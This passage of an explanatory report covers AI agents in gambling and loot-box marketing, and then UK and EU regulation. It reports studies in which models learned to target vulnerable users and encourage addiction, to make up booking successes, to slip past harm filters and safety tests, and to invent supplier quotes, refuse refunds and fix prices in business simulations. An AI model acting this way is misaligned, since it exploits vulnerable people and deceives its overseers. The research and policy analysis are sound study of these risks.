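One of the Massachusetts experts suggested having a second model check each offer, with the instruction "don't create patterns of play that are associated with compulsive gambling". This could catch tactics that no fixed rule covers. But an agent that kept revising rejected offers until one passed might learn which tactics the second model fails to detect, so staff would need to review the rejected offers as well as the approved ones.

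## How language-model agents behave when rewarded for engagement or revenue

Anna and the agent that exploited her loneliness are imaginary, and no public experiment appears to have put a language-model agent in charge of a casino, a sportsbook or a loot box shop. *AI Native Games* (2026), a survey of video games built around AI, warns that a companion character could pressure a player to return and that a game could adjust how scarce items are for each player, but it doesn't test either idea.

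Researchers have tested parts of the problem separately. They have trained models on users' approval and on sales, scored agents on the profits of a simulated business, and measured how well models persuade real people to give money away.

### Training a model on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when its reward is a thumbs-up from the user. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training and gave almost entirely harmless answers. Each round of training had four steps:

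1. The model replied to simulated users, each with their own background and problem.
2. A second model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as drinking, theft or gambling, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to give such replies. One user was a pharmacist who kept buying scratch cards and was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to pay for more. The trained model called her plan clever and described it as "just borrowing against your future winnings".

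In another setting, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, such as online bingo to relax after work. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This result is less realistic, because the researchers set up the experiment so that users who took the risk enjoyed it and then rated the model more highly.

Most people presumably don't reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users who responded well to such encouragement. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The model still learned to encourage addiction in the 2% while replying appropriately to everyone else, because that combination earned the highest reward. A contextual bandit similarly increases its reward when it sends a message after a loss only to the people who respond to it.

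The researchers had made the susceptible users easy to find by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They then ran versions in which half of the users were susceptible but harder to identify. In one, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

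An operator therefore couldn't rely on hiding risk scores from an agent trained this way. The agent could use any detail that vulnerable players tend to share, such as a favourite slot game or a habit of logging in at 3 a.m.

Williams and colleagues' experiment involved no real people, and it depends on the assumption that a few users reward harmful advice. That assumption is quite plausible in gambling, where someone who can't stop may deposit money after an encouraging message. A bigger difference from real gambling is that the researchers retrained their model after every round, whereas an operator might rent a ready-made model, give it instructions and never retrain it.

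### Why average tests miss the problem

Suppose 2% of an operator's customers are vulnerable, and an agent behaves harmfully in 90% of its conversations with them but never with anyone else. The result of a test depends almost entirely on whose conversations the tester checks:

| 1,000 conversations checked | With vulnerable customers | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random customers | 20 | 18 | 1.8% |
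| Vulnerable customers only | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| General test questions with no sign of vulnerability | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A manager could easily dismiss 1.8% as occasional mistakes. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable customers.

Williams and colleagues got a result like the one in the last row. They gave their trained models public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as before training.

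Operators can avoid this mistake by testing the agent on vulnerable customers as a separate group, but they first have to identify those customers. They could invent customers who mention missed rent, although the experiment with favourite colours suggests that invented customers might lack the clue the agent has learned to use. Records of people who later self-excluded would be more likely to contain that clue.

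### Training a model to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to succeed in a market instead of to win approval. Each model wrote two sales pitches for each of a range of electronic goods, 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They ran the same experiment with election messages and social media posts.

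Another model then checked the messages for false or misleading content, for example by comparing a pitch with the product description. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention silicone.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests with the untrained version, where 50% would be a tie.

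| Task | Model | Gain | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Under the simpler method, Llama gained 6.3 points in sales and its misleading pitches rose by 5.7%. Under text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and its misleading pitches rose by 14.0%.

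The 14% rise also amounts to only 32 more misleading pitches in every 10,000, because the starting rate was low. That could still matter to a large operator, since a million messages would include about 3,200 extra misleading ones.

It is less clear that deception increased sales. Qwen's pitches became 40% more likely to mislead but hardly sold better, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. Training for success therefore seems to make harmful content more common, even if that content doesn't always cause the success.

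The trained version of Llama did better than the untrained version with real people as well as simulated customers. People compared pitches from the two versions 925 times, and 56.2% of the time they said the trained version's pitch would make them more likely to buy. Nobody had to spend any money, so this is weaker evidence than actual sales.

An operator that trained an agent to increase deposits might get similar results, such as messages that misstate the conditions of a free bet. The operator could catch many of these by checking each message against the official terms. But the friendly, well-timed message to Anna would pass that check because it was true.

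### Running a business for profit

An agent may not need special training to treat customers badly. The company Andon Labs gives ready-made models a simulated vending machine business and observes how they run it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a simulated year. TechFeed reports that it starts with $500 and that its score depends only on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run rival machines and can email, trade with and pay one another.

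The newest detailed results, from July 2026, are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, or about $1.42 per run, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It finished with around $7,000. The refunds look very low, but we would need to know how many customers had a valid claim to judge how badly it treated them.

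Opus 5 also invented quotes from competitors when it negotiated with suppliers. It broke 11 truces with rival agents across all the runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT model and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings could be correct, because a model that rarely deceives people in ordinary use may do so more often when it has a profit target and rivals.

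Earlier tests in 2026 show how much behaviour varies between models, even from the same developer:

| Model | Month | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | Refused refunds and lied to suppliers |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Used "clean tactics" and beat Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Joined fewer price cartels than earlier models, but earned less |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Lied to a supplier and proposed price-fixing to rivals |
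| Claude Opus 5 | July | Paid almost no refunds and invented quotes |

The April results come from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relies on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and so had a reason to publicise a win for its model. The other two reports come from Andon Labs, which ran the tests. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, its successor in the tests, went back to deceptive negotiation. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

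Opus 4.8's lower profits suggest that good behaviour can cost money. In the July Arena, however, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5, despite breaking far fewer truces. With so few models and so many differences between them, the tests don't settle whether honesty reduces profit.

A casino withdrawal is similar to a refund in that both take money out of the operator's account. An agent scored on its bank balance could find reasons to delay withdrawals, which would give customers time to cancel them and keep playing. But the simulation can't show how an agent would treat people who have lost control, because its vending machine customers aren't addicted. A customer who feels cheated by a vending machine can easily buy a drink elsewhere, whereas a person with a gambling problem may come back however badly the casino treats them.

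*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes another simulation, in which language-model agents sold goods online and depended on their reputations. Nobody told them to cheat. When the researchers probed their intentions, every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad review could no longer reduce future sales. About 63% also intended to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. These were plans, not completed frauds, but they suggest that an agent may treat people well only while it expects to earn more from them. A casino agent would therefore have the least to lose from mistreating customers who were about to leave for good.

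### Persuading people to give money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on people with real money, whereas the simulations used models as customers. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser, or with a chatbot about something unrelated. The 18 fundraisers came from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

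| Conversation before the decision | Participants | Extra donation from each £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fundraiser | 1,019 | 6.6p |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p |

The extra donations are relative to those of the 341 people who had an unrelated conversation. The AI was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers. It persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

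These results make it more plausible that an agent could be as persuasive as a VIP host, at least in text. But the fundraisers were strangers to the people they wrote to, while a host may have known a customer for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced salespeople might also do better than the people they tested.

Donating part of a £1 gift is much easier than betting your own rent money. The participants had also signed up for a paid study and chatted for a median of ten minutes, longer than many people would chat with a bookmaker.

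When the researchers contacted participants again about four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. This may matter less to a casino than to a political campaign, which needs voters to stay persuaded until election day. A casino needs only an immediate deposit, and it can message the player again the next day. The experiment doesn't show whether repeated attempts would work as well as the first.

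The same paper offers a likely reason for the AI's advantage. In its experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly. Elite debaters, including four world champions, averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half per message. The AI made around 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Across the groups of people and models that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, those that made more claims were also more persuasive.

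Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. This would be a serious problem in sports betting, where an agent could produce dozens of statistics in favour of a bet within seconds. Even if every statistic were true, the house edge would be the same.

### Hidden persuasion

An agent could also slip its message into ordinary conversation instead of making an open sales pitch. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting to know a general-purpose chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot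 throughout. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

The hidden arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, did detect an effect of the hidden arguments, but it was about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

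One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never saw a mention of it.

Missed opportunities don't explain the whole gap, though. On the combined measure, the hidden arguments had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If the effect on the 40% was zero, then the average for the other 60% was:

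0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, about six times as large. A passing remark seems much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

A chatbot in a betting app would have far more opportunities to mention odds, because its users already want to talk about sport. The Sportsbet chatbot that imitated a football commentator could do so in almost any conversation without seeming to change the subject. The results of Velez and colleagues still suggest that each mention would have little effect on most people.

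Bookmakers also don't need to hide that they sell bets, so the open conversation may be the better guide to what an agent could achieve. Their difficulty would be keeping customers in the conversation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to chat, and an operator could similarly offer customers a free bet.

Both experiments measured average effects on the public. Someone who already feels an urge to gamble may need much less persuasion than someone with a settled view on welfare policy. A weak prompt could therefore have a large effect on a small group while barely changing the average. Neither experiment tested for this among people with gambling problems.

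### Chatbots that recommend unlicensed casinos

People with gambling problems can also get harmful advice from chatbots that don't profit from their losses. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026), a report by the newsroom Investigate Europe, describes a two-week test of seven leading chatbots in ten European countries. The chatbots recommended unlicensed gambling sites in three-quarters of their replies.

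All seven chatbots recommended sites that could let people in Britain get around their self-exclusion. In Greece, ChatGPT praised ten casinos that were all on the national regulator's blacklist. Some replies included warnings, and Microsoft's Copilot listed casinos in France but said it didn't encourage their use. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed sites.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had refused to help with illicit behaviour and had offered factual information and lawful alternatives. This is hard to reconcile with the blacklisted casinos in Greece, unless the company meant other answers from ChatGPT.

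Some of the reporters' questions asked for sites with weaker checks, so the three-quarters figure is not the chance that an ordinary question about gambling leads to an unlicensed casino. The test measured what chatbots wrote, not what gamblers did next. Its most worrying result is about self-exclusion, which protects people only if they can't easily find somewhere else to play.

As far as anyone knows, none of these chatbots was earning commission from the casinos. Paulo Dimas, who leads Portugal's Center for Responsible AI, blames training data. He told Investigate Europe that illegal operators fill the internet with promotional pages, and the models learn from them. If he is right, removing the profit motive wouldn't solve this problem. A developer could do more by checking every casino that a chatbot names against regulators' lists of licensed operators.

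### Models as gamblers

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, put language models on the other side of the bet. Six models played a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%. The expected return on a $10 bet was:

0.3 × $30 − $10 = −$1

Each bet lost 10% on average, so the best decision was not to play. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. In half of the games they had to bet $10 each round, and in the other half they could bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100.

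Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy when bets were fixed, compared with 5% to 72% when the models could choose how much to bet. Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely, so the researchers also ran games in which both groups had the same maximum bet. On average across three models, those that could choose their bets still went bankrupt more often.

In a further experiment, one Llama model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once and had to keep it, but in 85% when it could choose again after each round. Like a person chasing losses, it tended to bet a larger share of its remaining money after losing. When it had to keep the same stake, it usually stopped after its first loss.

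In a related investment game, asking models to set their own profit goal increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised their goal during play instead of stopping when they reached it.

These results are relevant to betting assistants, which might repeat gamblers' mistaken reasoning to their users, and to any agent that places bets with a customer's money. They don't show how a model would treat customers if it ran the casino, or that a model can crave a bet. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe patterns of play. The six models they tested are old and mostly small, so current ones may play better.

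### What reduced the behaviour

Instructions to behave well often failed when the reward favoured something else. The models El and Zou trained became more deceptive even when explicitly told to remain truthful. In one Arena run, Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible breach of American competition law but later proposed similar arrangements. An agent might likewise explain a gambling regulation correctly and still look for a way around it.

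Lee and colleagues had more success with an instruction that changed the goal. Telling models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap in bankruptcies between fixed and free betting in every model that received the instruction, although telling them to maximise their final balance didn't close it. This suggests it would be better to give a casino agent an objective that penalises harm than to ask it for revenue and add a warning about vulnerable players.

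Developers can train models to behave better, as Opus 4.8 shows, but later training can undo the improvement. Williams and colleagues started with a model that had safety training, and rewards from users overrode that training within a few rounds. Mixing in standard safety examples throughout, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the model's harmful advice. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, so an operator that relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

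The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped but could lead to subtler manipulation. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking system always failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but with the filter it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter recognised lies much more easily than gentle suggestions, so a similar filter could miss a casino agent's attempts to discourage withdrawals.

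Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and very rarely stated openly that it planned to exploit someone.

Limiting the length and speed of a model's messages had a clearer effect. In one experiment on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short as those of elite debaters, and as slowly. Its persuasive effect fell by roughly 30%, to the same level as that of elite debaters who had received extra coaching. A regulator could limit marketing agents in a similar way without judging the content of any message, although the effect on bets might differ.

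Fixed stakes also protected the models in the slot-machine study, whatever reasoning they used. For human customers, the equivalent is a stake or deposit limit that neither the customer nor the agent can raise during a session. A hard block on contacting flagged customers wouldn't depend on the agent's good behaviour either, but none of these experiments tested one.

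## Regulation in the United Kingdom

British gambling law places its duties on the company that holds the licence. A bookmaker must therefore follow the same rules whether an employee, a scoring model or a language-model agent chooses its offers. The main rules on harm, marketing and bonuses don't mention AI.

The Gambling Act 2005 created the Gambling Commission and set three objectives: to keep crime out of gambling, keep gambling fair and open, and protect children and vulnerable people. The Commission licenses operators that serve customers in Great Britain and attaches conditions to each licence. Its social responsibility codes are also licence conditions, so an operator that breaks one risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its licence. Ministers can add further conditions through regulations that Parliament approves. Northern Ireland makes its own gambling policy, according to the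 *Government response to consultation* on slot stakes.

Licensed gambling companies must also comply with data protection law, which the Information Commissioner enforces. This law governs profiling and consent, the subject of the Sky Betting case. It also lets people object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

### The duty to act on signs of harm

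The most important rule for adaptive software is the Gambling Commission's code provision 3.4.3, which covers how online operators deal with customers at risk. Most of it took effect on 12 September 2022. The ban on marketing to people who show strong signs of harm took effect on 12 February 2023, and the duty to take account of the Commission's guidance on 31 October 2023.

An operator must monitor each customer from the moment the account opens. It must track at least seven things: how much the customer spends, the pattern of spending, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, what the customer tells staff, the use of tools such as deposit limits, and account details such as failed deposits. It must then respond in proportion to what it finds, check whether the response worked, and take stronger action if it did not.

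When a customer shows strong signs of harm, the operator must stop marketing to them and prevent them from taking up new bonuses. It also needs automated processes that act quickly. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) gives the example of software that blocks deposits at once and leaves the final decision to a member of staff. The Commission expects operators to give the same protection overnight as during the day, because the highest-risk customers are much more likely to gamble at night.

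Each operator defines "strong indicators of harm" for itself, which weakens this hard block. The Gambling Commission tries to limit that freedom by telling operators to base spending thresholds on what their customers can realistically afford. It warns that operators have often set them far too high, as Sky Betting & Gaming did for RTM. But an operator can depart from the guidance if it shows that another method works equally well.

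Each year, operators must also contact or restrict a share of their customers at least equal to the published rate of problem gambling for the products they sell. An operator with 100,000 customers and a rate of 2% must reach at least 2,000 people. An email encouraging a customer to set a deposit limit counts towards this minimum. If the operator picked the 2,000 customers at random, it would meet the minimum but reach only about 40 of its 2,000 problem gamblers. It would be breaching its duty to identify harm, but nobody could detect the breach from the count alone.

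The minimum may also be too low. The guidance takes its rates from a 2018 health survey. In 2019, the Commission's advisers estimated that 0.7% of all adults were problem gamblers. The Commission's 2025 survey found 2.4%, although part of the difference comes from a change in method.

The code tells operators to review automated action manually "in each individual customer's case", but the guidance requires a full review only if the customer contests the decision. Customers have a right to contest only automated action meant to protect them from harm, such as a block on deposits. The code gives them no similar right to ask a person to reconsider an algorithm's decision to send a free bet.

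The Gambling Commission penalises operators that break its rules. In March 2023, three companies in the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million for safer-gambling and money-laundering failures, which included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. In another case, the Commission found that an operator's only automatic controls were financial limits, so no system responded in real time to other behaviour that strongly suggested harm.

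### Consent and bonuses

Since 1 May 2025, customers have had to opt in to direct marketing separately for each product and each channel. The Gambling Commission's *5.1.12* lists the products as betting, casino and bingo, and the channels as phone calls, emails and texts. An operator can't lawfully send texts about betting or emails about slots to someone who has agreed only to emails about betting. If the operator asks customers to confirm their choices, it can't use that step to encourage them to change their minds.

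Under this rule, if a model finds that certain football bettors would lose a lot on slots, the operator can't email them about slots unless they have asked for casino marketing. But according to Keystone Law's *Direct marketing changes for remote gambling operators*, the rule doesn't cover push notifications, which Paddy Power sent to people who had self-excluded. It also doesn't require a separate opt-in for bonuses or limit how many messages a customer can receive. The rule would allow the two emails a day that RTM received if he had ticked the right boxes.

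Two limits on bonuses took effect on 19 January 2026 (Rajania, 2025, *Socially responsible incentives*). Operators can no longer combine different products in one offer, such as free casino spins for placing a football bet. They also can't make customers stake a bonus more than ten times before withdrawing the money.

Some operators had required players to stake the value of a bonus 60 times before withdrawing winnings, according to the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* (2025). On a slot with a 5% house edge, a £10 bonus then required £600 of stakes, with an expected loss of £30. The new cap of 10 times reduces the stakes to £100 and the expected loss to £5.

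But operators can still choose to count only part of each stake. If bets on roulette count at 30%, the customer has to stake £333 to release the same bonus. At roulette's 2.7% house edge, the expected loss is £9, nearly the whole bonus.

The Gambling Commission had also proposed requiring operators to ensure that a bonus's design "does not lead to excessive intensity of gambling". It dropped the idea after operators objected that nobody could define "excessive intensity". At the same time, it deleted an older rule that stopped operators from tying a bonus to playing for a set time or with a set frequency. The objection to the new wording was reasonable, but the old rule was easy to define and check. Without either rule, nothing specific stops software from selecting a free bet for playing five days in a row because it works best, though the operator's general duties on harm still apply.

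The two new limits cover the terms of a bonus but not who receives it. An operator can comply with both and still use an uplift model to send every bonus to people like player B.

### Stake limits and game speed

*The Gambling Act 2005 (Operating Licence Conditions) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* cap the stake on each online slot game at £5, or £2 for players under 25. The £5 limit took effect on 9 April 2025 and the £2 limit on 21 May, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*.

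The Commission also regulates how fast games can be played. Since 2021, each online slot game has had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The Commission then reviewed game design more widely and published its decisions in May 2024, according to CMS's *Gambling Law Reform Tracker*. Since January 2025, most other online casino games have had to last at least five seconds.

Together, the two slot limits put a ceiling on expected losses. At 2.5 seconds a game, a player can fit in 1,440 games an hour. With a 5% edge:

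0.05 × £5 × 1,440 = £360 expected loss per hour

A player under 25 who stakes the £2 maximum on every online slots game can expect to lose £144 an hour. Before the stake limits were introduced, someone who staked £50 a game at the same speed could expect to lose £3,600 an hour. The limits therefore mainly prevent extreme losses, since £144 an hour is still a very large sum for someone on a low wage.

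An agent could learn the best moment to suggest a slot game, but it couldn't raise the stake above £5. It could suggest roulette or a microbet instead, because the limit covers only games with reels or similar displays. The government must review the limits by April 2030 and could usefully check whether the heaviest slot players moved to other products.

### Financial risk assessments

In August 2024, the Gambling Commission began requiring operators to run a basic financial check on customers whose net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) exceeded £500 in 30 days. It lowered the threshold to £150 on 28 February 2025. The check uses public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments for debt, so it misses people who have fallen behind on a loan if the lender hasn't gone to court.

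The new assessments use private credit records, which show such problems earlier. According to the Gambling Commission, the Information Commissioner confirmed in July 2023 that data protection law allows this if companies are open about it and keep it proportionate. A pilot with the largest online operators began in September 2024 and did not affect any customers. On 7 July 2026 the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) set out these thresholds for net deposits:

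| Stage | Customers aged 25 or over | Under-25s and other high-risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| First (largest operators) | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Interim | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| Final | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

A credit reference agency gives the operator an overall risk assessment and reports whether the customer has defaulted on a debt, has several debts in arrears, has significant arrears, or has a debt management plan. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, explains that one missed phone bill would matter much less than a year of missed mortgage payments. The assessment doesn't affect the customer's credit score, and the operator can't use the results for commercial purposes. If the assessment reveals difficulties, the operator decides how to respond, for example by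 reducing marketing or helping the customer set a deposit limit.

The Commission's case rests on evidence that high spenders are two to four times as likely as other people to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. These ratios don't mean that most high spenders are in trouble. If 1% of other people had a debt management plan, 2–4% of high spenders would. That is a good reason to check individual records instead of restricting everyone above a threshold.

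The first stage will reach very few people, since fewer than 0.5% of customers ever deposit £5,000 in a day. It has no 90-day limit, so a customer could deposit £4,900 every day for a month, a total of £147,000, without triggering an assessment. The final stage would be far more useful for someone like RTM, who lost £46,000 in less than two years. He lost an average of more than £6,000 every 90 days, twice the final threshold. On his wages, he would probably never have reached the first-stage threshold.

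It is unclear when either stage will begin. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* on 17 November that the Commission would confirm the timeline for the first stage at the end of the year. During the early stages, the Commission won't punish an operator for failing to act on an assessment. But all its other rules still apply, and the guidance on harm already lists financial difficulty as a source of vulnerability. An operator that learned about a customer's defaults and kept sending free bets would therefore still risk punishment.

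### The industry's objections

The Betting and Gaming Council, the main trade body, argues that the data are unreliable because different credit agencies can give different results for the same customer. Its chief executive, Grainne Hurst, told Gaming Intelligence that customers risk "being wrongly identified as financially vulnerable". Rhodes replies that when agencies disagree, one of them has most likely underestimated the customer's difficulties or updated its records at a different time. If she is right, these disagreements will make operators miss people in trouble more often than they flag people who are fine. Hurst also complained that the Commission had not published a full evaluation of the pilot. The criticism is fair, because outsiders couldn't check Rhodes's answer without one.

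The British Horseracing Authority fears that racing could lose income. It relies on a projection by the Betting and Gaming Council that about 120,000 racing bettors could be asked for documents such as payslips. The council assumes that 96,000 of them would refuse, which would cost the sport more than £13 million a year in income from a levy on bookmakers.

That number is hard to reconcile with the pilot. The Commission expects operators to assess fewer than 3% of accounts and says that credit agencies could assess 97% of those without documents. The industry says 22.5 million adults bet each month. If each of them had four online accounts, which is generous, the remaining cases would come to:

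22.5 million × 4 × 3% × 3% ≈ 81,000 accounts

This covers all betting, not just racing, and counts people more than once if they hold several accounts. The projection therefore seems to assume that operators would also ask for documents from many people whom the agencies had already assessed. Operators might do so if they don't trust the data. Rhodes says that routine requests of this kind would serve no regulatory purpose. The Commission could reduce the risk by stating clearly when operators may ask for documents.

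Both organisations also warn that checks will push customers to illegal sites. The danger is real, and chatbots readily recommended such sites in Investigate Europe's test. But many operators already ask high spenders for documents, so checks that need no paperwork could also keep some customers in the licensed market.

### Proposals for stricter rules

In September 2019 the Gambling Commission's panel of technology advisers recommended that the Commission consider regulating design techniques that encourage addictive use. The Commission's *Digital Advisory Panel Advice* (2021) also proposed that operators report each year on their progress in directing adverts, free bets and bonuses away from at-risk gamblers. The panel feared that an unscrupulous operator could use data to target vulnerable groups "undetected".

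The rules on harm, consent and bonuses don't require such an annual report. The panel also advised the Commission against building its own technology to monitor operators, because the Commission's strength lay in setting rules. That advice now looks less convincing, since a regulator would need some technology of its own to test an agent on imaginary customers.

In September 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising across Great Britain (Dawson, 2026, *House of Lords committee calls for comprehensive ban on gambling ads*). The committee can only make recommendations, so a ban would need government action. The ban's effect on adaptive marketing would depend on how it defined advertising. If it covered television and football shirts but not private messages, operators could still send tailored offers and might spend more of their budget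 on them.

### Why most loot boxes fall outside the Act

Under the Gambling Act, gaming means playing a game of chance for a prize, and a prize has to be money or something worth money. An item that players can use only inside the game and can't cash out generally doesn't count as a prize. The publisher then needs no gambling licence, and none of the Gambling Commission's rules on harm, marketing or stakes applies. This distinction is harder to apply when players can sell items for money on unofficial resale sites.

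In July 2022 the government decided not to extend the Act to loot boxes and asked the industry to improve its own protections. A year later the trade body Ukie published 11 principles. Publishers agreed to use technical controls to stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent, to tell customers when a game contains them, and to publish the odds. They also promised to give generous refunds when a child buys without permission and to act against unofficial resale.

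Keeping these promises is voluntary, because the Gambling Commission can't fine a publisher for breaking one. *Better than industry self-regulation*, the South Korean study, found that companies complied better with an enforced law on publishing odds than with voluntary rules elsewhere. The British government stepped up pressure on the industry in 2026.

A publisher could comply fully with the principles and still use most forms of tailoring, because the principles set no limit on personalised prices, the timing of offers, or matchmaking that encourages spending. General consumer law bans misleading and aggressive selling, and data protection law limits the profiling of children. But publishers, unlike bookmakers, have no duty to look for signs of harm and stop sending offers when they find them.

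### An agent that writes its own offers

If a British bookmaker used the agent that brought back Anna, the customer who gambled when her house felt quiet, the bookmaker would be responsible for what the agent did. Even if it rented the agent from a supplier, it would have to monitor Anna's account and act in time.

The agent could email Anna about tennis only if she had opted in to emails about betting. The Gambling Commission treats individually targeted offers as bonuses, so the agent's £5 free bet would count as one. The bookmaker would therefore have to withhold it if Anna showed strong signs of harm.

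Anna's remark to the support chatbot matters because the guidance includes hints from customers among the signs of harm. One of its examples is a customer who mentions a bereavement in a chat. The operator should then look for other signs, watch the account closely and make sure that the customer has suitable limits. To help others avoid the same mistake, the guidance also describes an operator that kept offering bonuses to a customer who had mentioned both a bereavement and trouble with gambling.

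An operator whose agent reads every chat would struggle to argue that it hadn't noticed such a remark. But mentioning a quiet house is a much weaker hint than mentioning a bereavement, and on its own it would hardly count as a strong sign of harm, so the bookmaker could probably keep marketing to Anna.

The agent's cheaper plan, to offer conversation instead of the £5, would avoid the bonus rules altogether. A message that tries to bring Anna back is probably still direct marketing, so she could opt out of it. It is less clear whether the chat counts as direct marketing if she opens it herself and the agent keeps her talking until she bets. The mandatory block on bonuses also doesn't cover non-monetary gifts, although the Commission expects operators to continue them only if they don't increase the risk of harm.

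Another gap arises because AI agents can give customers personal attention at little cost. The Gambling Commission's special rules for VIP schemes apply only to customers whom the operator designates as high-value. An agent could give someone who loses £600 a year the kind of attention a VIP host provides without the operator designating that person as high-value.

No British gambling rule limits the objective that a bookmaker can give its software. Operators' broad duty to minimise harm might cover an agent that clearly exploited vulnerable people, but the Gambling Commission would first have to detect the exploitation across thousands of different messages. Operators must already test whether their steps to reduce harm work. If the Commission extended that duty to marketing, a bookmaker would have to show how the agent's messages affected the customers most at risk.

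## Regulation in Belgium and the European Union

Belgium's Gaming and Betting Act can apply to loot boxes even when their prizes aren't worth money, whereas British gambling law excludes most loot boxes for that reason. In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in three popular games were illegal gambling. The EU may soon stop publishers from selling loot boxes to children in any member state. Its AI Act already bans some software that manipulates people or exploits their weaknesses.

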